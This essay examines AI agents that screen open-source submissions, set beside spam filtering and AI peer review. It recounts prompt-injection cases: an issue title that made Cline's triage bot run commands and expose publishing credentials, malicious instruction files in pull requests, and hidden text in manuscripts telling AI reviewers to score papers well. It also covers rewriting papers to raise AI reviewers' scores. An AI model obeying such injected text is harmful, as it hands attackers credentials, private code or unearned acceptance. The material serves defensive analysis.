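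At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. The only change from the previous version was that it also installed OpenClaw. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later. Likhith (2026), writing for the security company StepSecurity, put downloads of the unauthorised version at about 4,000. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the incident's entry in a public database of security flaws, lists the severity as low, but someone could have used the same credential to publish something much worse.

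Cline has confirmed that the bot had the flaw, that the flaw could expose the publishing credentials, and that someone used one of those credentials for the release. Khan also showed, in a copy of the repository, that text in an issue's title could make the bot run commands. There is less evidence that the person behind the release got the credential by hijacking the bot. Khan found that the nightly job had failed suspiciously between 31 January and 3 February, and the failures looked like the effects of a tool Khan had written to demonstrate this kind of tampering. But Khan wrote that it was "unclear" whether the intruder had come in through the bot, though it was the most obvious route.

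Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states as fact that the attacker exploited the bot, whereas AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says that the attacker "reportedly" did. The attacker probably did exploit it, since the flaw was open for seven weeks and led to the credential that the intruder used, but nobody has published a record of the hijacking.

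The bot didn't need most of this power to do its job. An agent can read an issue, look through the code and suggest a reply without running commands on a machine that shares files with the release system. Cline now says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and unable to run commands.

### How common the weakness is

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, looked for similar weaknesses in 13,392 automated jobs that use AI on GitHub. Their software traced whether a stranger's text could reach a model and then influence something important, such as a command. It flagged 519 cases, and the researchers confirmed 496 of them, or about four for every hundred jobs, as exploitable under their assumptions about what an attacker can do. Some would do little damage. For instance, one of the study's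 examples is a job in OpenAI's Codex repository that chooses labels for issues, and its last step only applies them.

The AI tools that these jobs use rarely limit who can trigger them. Of the 1,033 tools that Wang and colleagues examined, only 21 had an explicit control for this, and a project can set even those to let anyone trigger them. The researchers also reported 187 previously unknown flaws to maintainers but had received only 26 replies by the time they wrote. Maintainers had accepted or fixed the problem in 24 cases. Those who have too many reports to read may also miss a report about a flaw in their defending agent.

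*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven kinds of attack on tools from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline by running real jobs in temporary GitHub repositories. Each company's tool was open to at least one serious attack, though for Google's tool the researchers changed a setting to make the repository's secrets available when outsiders submitted code. The worst cases involved files that coding agents read for instructions when they start. An outsider could include such a file in a pull request, and the agent reviewing the request would treat the file as guidance from the agent's owner.

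The same study suggests that projects shouldn't rely on simulated tests. Isbarov and colleagues compared the results of 69 possible attacks in real jobs with the predictions of three existing simulators. Fourteen attacks worked. Two simulators missed all 14, and the third missed 10, mainly because they didn't reproduce the files and credentials on a real machine. None of the three was designed for this setting.

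Other cases since the start of 2026 show that defending agents are a target, though often not the easiest one. In February, an AI-powered bot called hackerbot-claw attacked automated jobs at seven projects and ran its own code at five, according to a summary on the news site daily.dev. It also tried to plant instructions for Claude Code, which detected the attempt. On 1 September, someone hid commands in issues, pull requests and comments across 61 repositories. Owen (2026) explains in *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* that they targeted ordinary scripts that paste a stranger's text into a command. Researchers found evidence that the commands had run in two cases. So replacing a language model with fixed rules doesn't make a system safe if it still runs commands written by strangers.

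In a demonstration published in July, the security company Noma got an agent in GitHub's Agentic Workflows feature to publish information from a private repository. The attacker only had to post an issue in a public repository of the same organisation. Levi (2026), in *GitLost*, calls this a critical vulnerability in GitHub's feature, whereas Expert Insights (2026), in *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo*, blames the agent's configuration. Either way, the attack depended on an agent that read public issues also having access to private code.

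### Defences tested in 2026

One approach is to make the model or its filter better at recognising injected instructions. The results depend heavily on whether the attacker adapts to the defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests such defences by rewriting attacks to make them more effective. A filter called PIGuard blocked every attack from a fixed set, but 28% succeeded after AutoDojo adapted them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (Asokan, 2026) reports better results from training a model against a wide variety of simulated attacks. Each of six adaptive attacks then succeeded less than 10% of the time, averaging about 3% and 4% for the two models tested.

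A defense that lets 3% of attacks succeed is poor protection for publishing credentials, though it would be excellent for a spam filter. If each attempt independently has a 3% chance, an attacker has about a 50% chance of at least one success after 23 attempts and a 95% chance after 100. In practice attempts aren't independent, because an attack that fails once may fail every time. But attempts take very little effort, and a receiver that gets hundreds of submissions a week may not notice a few dozen strange ones.

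Another approach puts fixed rules outside the model to limit what it can do, even if an attacker has hijacked it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one such system, Progent, cut the average success rate of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written by hand to get around the rules did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one adaptive attack, and the paper warns that researchers have tested most defences of this type only against fixed sets of attacks. Filters and trained models also did well in such tests until adaptive attacks broke twelve of them more than 90% of the time.

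Microsoft recommends that an agent not have all three of these abilities at once: reading text from strangers, accessing secrets or sensitive systems, and changing things or sending information out. A defending agent has to read text from strangers, so it must give up one of the other two. ClawSweeper's reading agent can't change anything on GitHub. Vercel's factory gives each agent only the secrets its task needs and restricts where the agent can send data.

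The rule works only if the owner knows what the agent can reach. Cline's bot had no direct access to the publishing credentials, so someone checking its official permissions might have decided it was safe. Microsoft found a similar gap in Anthropic's tool for running Claude Code on GitHub. The tool hid secrets from the commands the agent ran, but the agent could still find them with its file-reading function. Anthropic fixed this on 5 May 2026, six days after Microsoft reported it.

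### Authority and exposure

The more a defending agent can do without a person, the more labour it can save and the more an attacker can gain by hijacking it. Letting the agent act alone is worthwhile when b > h·s·L, where b is the value of the labour saved per submission, h is the share of submissions that are attacks, s is the chance that an attack succeeds, and L is the loss when one does.

In the earlier worked example, the agent passed a fifth of submissions on to a person and saved $23.50 per submission. Suppose that 3% of attacks succeed and that a stolen publishing credential would cost $1 million. The agent is then worth using only if fewer than about one submission in 1,300 is an attack. If the worst outcome is a wrongly closed issue that costs $100 to put right, the expected loss is at most $3 per submission, even if every submission is an attack.

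The dollar figures are invented, but they show why limiting the loss L usually does more good than improving the model's resistance. Making attacks ten times less likely to succeed lets the receiver tolerate ten times as many attacks, while removing the publishing credential in this example reduces the loss by a factor of 10,000. The receiver also has more control over L, because attackers choose how often to try and can keep looking for an attack that works.

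The table compares what each system can do without a person's approval. The last column is inferred from the designs.

| System | What it can do without a maintainer | What a hijacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cline's former triage bot | Run commands on a machine that shared files with the release job | Credentials for publishing software to users |
| AI SDK factory | Test and write code in isolation, open pull requests | Secrets needed for one task, or a harmful change that a person might approve |
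| Astro's bot | Publish a trial version, then open a pull request if the reporter confirms the fix | Harmful code on the computer of anyone who installs the trial version |
| ClawSweeper | Close items for listed reasons, through a separate program | Wrong closures, which maintainers can reverse |

Much of the labour an agent saves is in reading, searching and testing, none of which requires credentials for publishing. Reproducing a bug does require running code that a stranger may have influenced. Vercel added its security measures when it built the agent for that step, and it runs every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage. A receiver can therefore often reduce the danger with more engineering work and still keep most of the labour saving. This is easier for Vercel than for a volunteer who installs a ready-made tool and keeps its default settings.

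Isolation doesn't protect the agent's judgement, though. Some of the attacks Isbarov and colleagues tested were meant to make a reviewing agent miss a harmful change. An attacker who manages this doesn't need to steal anything, because a person may then merge the change. At Vercel, a person approves every merge, but reviewers spend less time on changes that seem less risky, and they judge the risk partly from the agents' assessments. Reviewers there give documentation fixes only a quick look, but a change to documentation can be harmful, as it was in Microsoft's example.

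A project can instead require a maintainer's approval before the agent reads each submission. Isbarov and colleagues point out that this stops an attack only if the maintainer refuses. A person would also have to go back to looking through the queue first.

By November, OpenClaw had retired the commands that told ClawSweeper to repair pull requests and merge them automatically. Its documentation gives no reason. Next.js, by contrast, has recently begun to let agents close the clearest issues without a maintainer. A second agent looks for reasons to keep each issue open, and the agents can close at most 25 issues a week. An attacker who fooled both agents every time could therefore get up to 25 issues closed a week, and people could still ask for them to be reopened.

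## What the contest over email spam shows

Email spam is the longest-running contest between bulk senders and software that screens their messages. It provides clear evidence that senders changed their messages because software was screening them, which the agent floods of 2026 mostly don't yet provide. Spammers began adding strings of unrelated, innocent-looking words and breaking up suspicious words with stray punctuation. These tricks don't make a sales pitch more persuasive to a person, so they make sense only as a way to get past a filter.

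### How a Bayesian filter works

Early filters relied on rules that programmers wrote by hand. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) describes spending about six months on such rules. A rule that looked only for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in Graham's collection, along with 1.2% of the legitimate mail. The last few per cent of spam were much harder to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate messages.

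Graham then wrote a program that learned from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. Suppose a word occurs b times in B spam messages and g times in G legitimate ones. The program estimates the probability that a message containing the word is spam as

p = (b/B) / (b/B + 2g/G)

The 2 counts legitimate uses double, which makes the filter less likely to block good mail. (Graham also caps both fractions at 1 and keeps p between 0.01 and 0.99.) When a message arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them using Bayes' rule:

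P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) / [(p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅)]

In Graham's mail, "sex" had a spam probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99. If a message contained only those two words, the top of the fraction would be 0.97 × 0.99 = 0.9603. The other product would be 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003, so P would be 0.9603/0.9606, or 99.97%. Graham's filter treats anything above 90% as spam.

Graham's filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail. *Better Bayesian Filtering* compares this with a Bayesian filter from 1998 that caught only 92% of spam and wrongly blocked 1.16% of legitimate messages. But Graham's filter was trained and tested on one person's mail, and a programmer's mail is probably easier than most to tell from spam. The word "Lisp", the name of a programming language, appeared in many of Graham's legitimate messages and in none of the spam, so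 it was strong evidence that a message was legitimate.

### Padding, pictures and retraining

The formula also shows why padding works. If the spammer adds one word with a probability of 0.01 to the two-word message, P falls from 99.97% to 97%, and the filter still marks the message as spam. A second such word lowers P to 25%, and the message gets through. One real spam message got past Graham's filter this way by accident, because it mentioned several programming languages and the surname of one of his friends.

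To do this on purpose, a spammer has to know which words a filter trusts. Graham hoped that training each filter on its owner's mail would keep those words secret. That helps with words like "Lisp", but a spammer can still use words that are common in almost everyone's legitimate mail and rare in spam.

Retraining a filter on padded messages that users have marked as spam gradually makes the padding words less useful to spammers. It also makes a misspelling meant to hide a suspicious word stronger evidence of spam than the word itself, because hardly anyone except spammers writes it that way. Spammers also put their text into images, which word-counting filters couldn't process, and filter developers responded by extracting the text and recognising repeated images.

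These disguises make spam worse at selling. Graham expected filters to reduce spam to a bland sentence and a link, which would attract fewer buyers than the lurid pitches it replaced. A spammer can always get a message past the filter if it doesn't sell anything, so the contest is over how much of the sales pitch can get through.

### Spam filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this trade-off as a formal game. The spammer can change a message in various ways, such as adding a word or swapping one for a synonym, and each change carries a penalty. The spammer finds the combination of changes with the lowest total penalty that gets the message past the filter, and uses it only if that penalty is smaller than the value of getting through.

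The improved filter expects this. For each innocent-looking message x′, it works out which spam messages the spammer would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P(x′ | spam, after disguise) = sum of P(x | spam) over every x that the spammer would send as x′

The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would have sent it unchanged. If x′ is the easiest disguise for many likely spam messages, the filter rates x′ as more likely to be spam, even though its words look harmless.

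Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages received by a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary Bayesian filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the same filter missed all 481, while the filter that expected the added words missed 93. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the improved one missed 164.

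The improved filter also made fewer mistakes with legitimate mail. In the test with added words, it blocked no legitimate messages, while the ordinary filter blocked two. A competent spammer would disguise an obvious spam message, so a message that looks like undisguised spam is more likely to be innocent.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that each side knows the other's costs and payoffs, that the spammer knows exactly how the original filter works, and that nobody has tampered with the messages used to train it. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) calls the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and studies attackers who have to work out a filter's rules for themselves. The information given to the filter matters at least as much. The filter recovered so well because it was given the kind and number of changes the spammer could make, an advantage it would not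 have had against a spammer who switched to images.

Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammer and the filter keep responding to each other, and the contest never stabilised. In one round the spammer added the most innocent words available. After retraining, the filter no longer treated those words as signs of legitimate email, so the spammer dropped them. Once they had disappeared from spam, the filter began counting them as innocent again and the spammer went back to them. The filter's performance alternated between two levels. The simulation shows that retraining on recent submissions can make a filter vulnerable again to an old trick. It doesn't prove that real contests cycle this way, because it allowed only one trick and the simulated spammer always modelled the filter as an ordinary Bayesian one.

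### What spam earns and what it costs

In the spring of 2008, computer scientists measured how often spam leads to a sale. They infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent spam, by running some of the machines that relayed its operators' orders to the computers sending the email. They changed the links in the outgoing messages so that anyone who clicked arrived at a harmless copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. The copy recorded what visitors tried to buy and showed an error page at checkout.

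Over 26 days, Storm tried to send about 347.6 million pharmacy messages through these machines, and roughly a quarter reached a mail server. The messages led to 10,522 visits to the copied site and 28 attempted purchases, or one for every 12.4 million messages. The purchases would have been worth $2,731.88, or about $7.86 per million messages.

By the earlier rule that a sender submits when p·v exceeds c, sending was worthwhile only if each message cost less than a thousandth of a cent. The going rate for hiring someone to send spam was a little under $80 per million messages, about ten times the revenue they brought in. The researchers suspected that Storm's operators were running the pharmacy campaign themselves and so didn't pay that rate. They estimated that the whole campaign might bring in $3.5 million a year, but they extrapolated this from 28 purchases and about 1.5% of the botnet.

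In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) drew on research by computer scientists who had infiltrated spammers' operations. The paper estimates that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in around $200 million a year worldwide, while spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion. The cost was about 100 times the revenue, even though it was counted only for the United States. Rao and Reiley add that the cost would have been much higher if firms had not already spent money on defences.

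A ratio this high means that stopping spam would be worth far more to recipients than sending it is worth to spammers. But recipients have no easy way to pay spammers to stop, and offering to pay would attract more spammers. Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) also point out that some people want to receive spam. The 28 attempted purchases support this, but they are too few among hundreds of millions of messages to change the overall balance much.

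### Why a better filter can increase spam

Graham predicted that good enough filters would make spam unprofitable and spammers would stop sending it. Reshef and Solan (2005), in *The Effect of Filters on Spam Mail*, built a model in which better filters can lead spammers to send more. Each potential buyer makes at most one purchase a year, and each message that reaches a buyer has a small chance of prompting that purchase. When buyers see hundreds of messages, the last few add almost no sales, because most buyers have already bought. If a filter removes most of the messages, each one that gets through is more likely to produce a sale, so sending more can be profitable.

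Suppose a single spammer advertises a product that one person in a thousand would spend $100 a year on. Each message a potential buyer sees has a 1% chance of leading to the purchase, and sending costs $10 per million messages. The spammer keeps sending until another message would cost more than it would earn on average. The table shows roughly how many messages the spammer sends to each address per year.

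| Share of spam that passes the filter | Messages sent | Messages delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 460 | 460 |
| 50% | 780 | 390 |
| 10% | 2,300 | 230 |
| 2% | 3,470 | 69 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0 |

A filter that blocks 90% of spam makes the spammer send five times as much, so the amount the user sees falls only by half. Sending stops being worthwhile only when the filter blocks more than about 99%. So Graham could be right about very good filters while Reshef and Solan are right about fairly good ones.

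In the model, raising the cost of sending always reduces the total number of messages sent. At $100 per million messages, the spammer in this example would send about 230 messages with no filter and almost none with a filter that blocks 90%.

In the model, people with weak filters do worst because spammers send everyone the same number of messages. When some users get better filters and volume rises, users with old filters receive more spam than before.

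The result depends on how much spammers earn relative to their costs. If ten spammers compete, better filters raise the volume of spam only while the first message sent to an address earns more than about 11 times what it costs. In the example above, it earns about 100 times its cost when there is no filter. As Reshef and Solan acknowledge, the model leaves out the possibility that spammers who send more are easier to catch. Reshef worked for Blue Security, an anti-spam company, so the conclusion that spending on filters alone may backfire wasn't disinterested.

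*Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, reaches a similar conclusion by treating people's attention as a shared resource, like a fishery. Each spammer gains from sending another message, but the clutter makes people less likely to notice anyone's spam. Filters clear the clutter, which helps the spammers who still get through. This argument holds even when there are many spammers, because too much spam reduces their total earnings.

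The article cites the continuing rise in spam as support for this theory. The rise is weak evidence, because botnets were also making spam cheaper to send during those years, which would have raised volume whether or not filters improved.

### What worked besides reading the message

Email providers supplemented content filters with checks on the sender. Originally, anyone could put any address in an email's "from" line. Under a standard called SPF, the owner of a domain such as example.com publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. A second standard, DKIM, adds a cryptographic signature that the receiving server can check. A third, DMARC, lets the domain's owner tell receivers what to do with messages that fail these checks. Google and Yahoo began requiring authentication from bulk senders in 2024, and Microsoft followed in 2025.

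Authentication makes a sender's reputation useful. If nobody can fake a sender's identity, a good record helps the sender's mail get through, and a bad record stays with the sender, at least until the sender buys a new domain. Authentication doesn't show that anyone wants a message, and spammers can authenticate their own domains.

Receivers also share records of which computers have sent spam. Researchers studying Storm checked 40,864 of its computers against one such blocklist, and 81% appeared on it at some point. Most were on the list before the researchers saw them receive any orders to send spam. Of those listed later, half appeared within an hour and a half. Mail systems that used this list or a similar one could therefore reject much of Storm's spam without reading it.

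This protection was very uneven. In the researchers' test accounts, about 7 in 100,000 pharmacy messages reached a Gmail inbox and none reached a Hotmail one, while their own department's commercial filter let through about 130 in 100,000. Many smaller mail systems seemed to have no effective defence. These figures come from one campaign in 2008, so they are weak evidence of how the same services perform now.

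Attacks on the spammers' equipment had mixed results. In November 2008, network companies cut off McColo, a hosting firm that several botnets depended on. Spam fell sharply around the world but recovered over the following months as spammers moved their operations elsewhere. They could buy domain names in bulk for as little as a dollar each and choose from thousands of hosting companies.

Banks were much harder to replace. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) explain in *Priceless* that an online shop needs a bank willing to accept card payments on its behalf. That bank is liable if customers dispute their payments, so it commonly withholds 10% of a risky shop's revenue for three to six months. A shop that loses its account may lose hundreds of thousands of dollars and need weeks to find another bank. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers bought goods advertised in spam and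 traced the payments. Three banks handled payments for the sites promoted by more than 95% of the spam they examined.

Companies whose products the shops were counterfeiting began to exploit this weakness by making test purchases, identifying the banks and complaining to the card networks, which could fine the banks. Visa also tightened its rules in 2011. McCoy and colleagues followed 40 sales programmes over two years and found that card sales of counterfeit software collapsed where brand owners pursued every account persistently. Less careful efforts against pharmacies did less damage, though some programmes closed and others turned to riskier ways of taking payment.

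Sellers adapted to the pressure on payments too. USENIX's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes middlemen who later began selling card processing to counterfeiters and promised to keep it running despite complaints. Still, card processing was scarce and slow to replace, whereas sellers could replace a blocked domain in a few minutes for a few dollars.

### How well the comparison fits agent floods

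The comparison works best for worthless submissions sent in bulk. It is weaker for a queue that mixes useful and useless submissions, because spam is easier to recognize. Most spam contains a sales pitch, which looks different from most people's ordinary mail, while a useless pull request can look almost exactly like a useful one. A pull request is useful if the code works and the project wants it. Counting words reveals neither, and tests can only show whether the code works.

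Mistakes also do more harm in filtering submissions than in filtering spam. People who miss a spam message almost never lose anything, so a mail provider can discard huge amounts of it as long as it protects real correspondence. Jazzband couldn't have discarded AI-generated pull requests so freely, because one in ten met its standards.

Large mail providers can also learn from many more examples. The same campaign arrives in millions of inboxes, and each user who presses "report spam" labels a message for everyone else in about a second. Graham's filter needed 8,000 messages for one person. A project that receives 100 submissions a month would take more than six years to collect that many, and labelling each one properly might take a maintainer half an hour. By then, the agents sending them would have changed. Modern language models need far fewer examples than a Bayesian filter, but someone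 still has to supply the project's standards.

GitHub is the closest equivalent to a large mail provider, since it can see one account send similar pull requests to hundreds of projects, while a maintainer of one project sees only one of them. Shared reputation could therefore help projects more than a better reviewing agent would, but the reputation would have to be harder to fake than OpenClaw's merge badges. New accounts are also easy to create, so a submitter could escape a bad reputation about as easily as a spammer switches domains.

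Language models weaken one of Graham's main assumptions, that spammers use a narrow and recognisable range of words. A model can rewrite the same pitch in many ways, in good prose and without the odd spellings that exposed earlier attempts to disguise spam. The message still has to lead the reader to a website or a payment, and it still comes from a server with a history. Defences that check the destination or the server should therefore hold up better than defences that check the wording. A pull request doesn't have to lead the maintainer to another site. The sender wants the code itself accepted, so the code needs checking.

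Other differences favour maintainers. A pull request that costs 50 cents to produce is about 6,000 times as expensive as one spam message at the 2008 rate. A spammer could carry on with one sale in 12.4 million messages, but the sender in the earlier example, with $100 to gain, needs a better than one in 200 chance of success to make a profit. If a defending agent cut the chance for junk to one in 1,000, that sender would lose money on average. Filtering should therefore discourage people who weigh the cost of a pull request against the likely gain sooner than it discouraged spammers. It won't discourage people who pay a flat subscription and count each extra attempt as free, or those who never work out their chances.

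The maintainer often controls the reward as well. A spammer's income comes from a few buyers, and the millions of people who delete the message can't stop that income. But the project itself gives out the bounty, the badge or the merged change. Ending a bounty, as curl did, resembles the campaign against the banks, except that the project can do it alone. It has no effect on people who want a line on a CV or sincerely hope to help.

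Defending agents also reveal more than most spam filters do. The *Communications of the ACM* article notes that spammers can test messages for free to learn which ones get blocked. An agent such as ClawSweeper also posts its reasons publicly. Honest contributors need those reasons to fix mistakes, but a sender's agent can use them to revise a bad submission until it passes. The article suggests wasting spammers' time with false information, such as replies from fake accounts, but that would be a poor choice for a project whose unwanted contributors are mostly beginners acting in good faith.

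Finally, a Bayesian filter gives an attacker very little power to misuse. A spammer who fools it gets one message into an inbox. The filter can't run a command or reveal a password, because it only counts a stranger's words. Fixed-rule checks, such as those in OpenClaw's Barnacle, have the same advantage as long as they never run anything a stranger wrote.

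## How senders adapt to automated judges: peer review

Peer reviewers often write papers themselves, whereas spammers rarely have to read their own campaigns. For each submission to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), authors must nominate one of themselves as a reviewer. A researcher who has asked a chatbot for help with several reviews therefore has a fair idea of how a chatbot will read their next paper.

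### More papers, and more AI-written reviews

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, and a paper at a leading one can change a career. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is among the largest. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, count 4,833 reviewed papers for its 2023 conference, 18,791 for 2026 and 40,458 for 2027. Reviewers had written 125,048 reviews for the 2027 conference by early November 2026. If each took three hours, that is about 188 years of full-time work.

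The reviews also became less informative. In a simulation fitted to each year's ratings, a paper in the top tenth by quality (the average opinion many independent reviewers would reach) had a one in eight chance of rejection in 2023 and one in four in 2027. Most of the decline in the final year came from ICLR's switch to a coarser rating scale and a drop from about four reviews per paper to about three. Arbuzov and colleagues can't explain why submissions more than doubled in a year. AI writing tools are an obvious possible cause, but the ratings don't show whether they were responsible.

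The evidence about reviewers is better. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) uses labels from Pangram, a detector of AI-written text. Of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, Pangram classed 21% as AI-generated, 43% as entirely human-written, and the rest as AI-edited to some degree. ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it.

Reviewers may have automated faster than authors. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, estimated that AI wrote more than 15% of the text in 27% of reviews for ICLR 2025, but in only 3% of papers. The comparison understates authors' use of AI, because papers are much longer than reviews and an author who had AI write only the introduction might fall below 15%. Still, AI-written reviews can't simply have been a response to AI-written papers.

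### What happened when conferences tried AI reviewers officially

AAAI-26, a general AI conference, ran the first full-scale trial of AI-written peer reviews between August and November 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which wrote one clearly labelled review for each of 22,977 papers. The reviews took less than a day to produce and cost under $1 a paper. The system assessed each paper's story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in separate steps. It could run Python code to check the mathematics and search the web for related work, and it criticised and revised its own draft. The reviews contained no scores and did not replace any human reviewers.

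Authors, reviewers and senior committee members completed 5,834 questionnaires, each about a single review. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the widest gap (0.67 points) for identifying technical errors. They rated the AI reviews worse for dwelling on minor issues and for making technical errors of their own. About 54% of those asked about an AI review found it useful, and 20% didn't. Among reviewers and committee members, 49% thought the AI missed something a human would probably have caught, and only 14% had changed their view of the paper because of it. The survey was voluntary, and the AI's advantage was larger among authors than among reviewers.

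Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 errors in copies of published papers. The full system caught 64% of them, while a single prompt asking for a review caught 43%. The system did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on errors about a paper's significance (45%). These figures don't measure false alarms.

In the cost formula, *a* was under a dollar, but *q* was 1 because people still reviewed every paper. The trial was not meant to save reviewers time, and some respondents complained that the AI reviews were so long that they added work.

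To save much labour, a conference would have to let AI reviews settle some decisions, and their scores would then matter. Baumann and colleagues compared human and AI scores on 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had received both. When an accepted paper was paired with a rejected one, the average human score ranked the accepted paper higher 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the average AI score. Area chairs, the senior researchers who recommend decisions, may have discounted reviews that looked machine-written, which would explain some of the gap.

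AI reviewers also tend to give higher scores than human reviewers. In tests by Baumann and colleagues on 60 papers, a GPT model gave an average score of 7.3 out of 10 and Claude gave 6.1, while human reviewers had given 4.3. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a much smaller difference among reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, where AI-written reviews averaged 4.43 and human-written ones 4.13. Perhaps many of the people who submitted AI-written reviews chose the score themselves.

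Newer models write much better reviews. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared human and Claude Opus 4.8 reviews of 124 papers. The human reviews came from a service that pays experts well to comment on drafts. GPT-5.5 judged the AI reviews better on every criterion, and former journal editors also preferred them in a sample, without knowing which reviews were which. The AI made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. This is strong evidence that AI can give good advice to authors who want it. But the authors in this study were looking for help with a draft, so they had no reason to write for an AI judge, unlike authors competing for a place at a conference.

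People also make the decisions in two later trials. NeurIPS's *ai reviewing experiment* compares reviewers who work without AI, with open-ended AI help, or with structured AI help, and area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which group wrote them. EMNLP, a conference on language processing, shows authors an AI review only after they have replied to the human ones. Both designs should show whether the reviews are useful, but neither gives authors much reason to try to fool the AI.

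### How authors can raise an AI reviewer's score

The crudest method is to give the AI reviewer orders. In 2025, some researchers hid text in their manuscripts that told any AI reviewer to be positive, a form of the prompt injection that also threatens triage bots. Human reviewers couldn't see this text, so, like the padding in spam, it shows that some senders had begun to write for a machine. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICLR 2026 and the computer vision conference CVPR now treat hidden instructions as collusion.

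A ban on rewriting would be much harder to enforce, because authors are free to improve their prose. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model each of the 60 papers along with an AI review and asked for a new version, a process they call "paper laundering". Across 24 combinations of models and prompts, the AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10, for about $0.25 a paper. The model ran no new experiments. Most of its changes were stylistic, such as more hedging and more words like "robust". Some other changes added interpretations that the results didn't support. The rewritten papers also became more like one another.

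Better writing might deserve a higher score. In June 2026, Li and colleagues reduced this problem by changing only the abstract, about 3.5% of the text of a conference paper. They used 40 papers that ICLR had rejected, 40 AI-written papers rejected by Agents4Science (a conference for research by AI agents) and 20 medical papers from the journal *Nature Communications*. A model wrote new abstracts in three styles. In the first it kept the meaning exactly, in the second it worked only from a summary of the paper, and in the third it exaggerated the contribution. AI reviewers then scored each paper eight times with the old abstract and eight times with the new one.

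Li and colleagues counted a rewrite as a success when it raised the paper's average score by a statistically significant amount. Taking the best of the three styles, they succeeded with about 38% of the rejected conference papers. Successful rewrites gained an average of 1.31 points from Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 from GPT-5.4 Mini, on a scale where 5 is just below the threshold for acceptance and 6 is just above it. The success rate was over 50% for papers the AI had initially rejected outright and under 30% for borderline ones. Scores for soundness and contribution rose more than scores for presentation, even though the rewrites didn't change the experiments. Rewriting a paper took about five minutes and cost $1.

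The headline gains cover only the successes. If the other papers' scores didn't change, a gain of 1.31 points for 38% of papers averages about half a point across all of them, close to what Baumann and colleagues found. Choosing the best of three attempts leaves more room for luck, but at this level of significance luck alone would produce successes for at most about 14% of papers. The effect is therefore real, but an individual author can't rely on it.

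The success rate also depends on the judge and the paper. The abstracts were optimised against small, cheap models. Those written for one model often worked on another, though less often. On the *Nature Communications* papers, which are about twice as long, the best single style succeeded 20% of the time with Gemini and 5% with GPT. A system like AAAI's, which examines correctness separately and runs code, might be harder to sway with an abstract, but the study didn't test one.

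### Whether AI reviewers prefer AI-written papers

If AI reviewers favoured text because it was AI-written, authors would have a reason to let AI write their papers even when they could do it better themselves. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), a simulation, AI reviewers gave AI-written papers higher scores than matched human-written ones. The researchers then took the 15 pairs in which the AI-written paper had the largest lead and asked people with graduate training in computer science to pick the better paper. Across two judgements per pair, they chose the human-written paper 17 times (57%) and the AI-written one 10 times (33%). These were the pairs on which the AI reviewers were most likely to be wrong.

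Sharma and colleagues, however, analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from real conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and found that AI-assisted reviews showed no special preference for AI-assisted papers after controlling for quality. At ICLR, AI-assisted reviews scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than unaided reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The gap was larger for AI-assisted papers because they were more often weak, and AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers of every kind.

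The two results are compatible. Most of the reviews in the conference data probably involved a person, and Sharma and colleagues found that human reviewers using AI were much less lenient than AI working alone. So there is little evidence that AI-written papers currently gain an unfair advantage at conferences, but one might arise if a conference let AI review papers alone. Baumann and colleagues saw a hint of such an advantage, since GPT reviewers tended to reward rewriting by GPT models more than Claude reviewers did.

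### Catching AI reviews at ICML 2026

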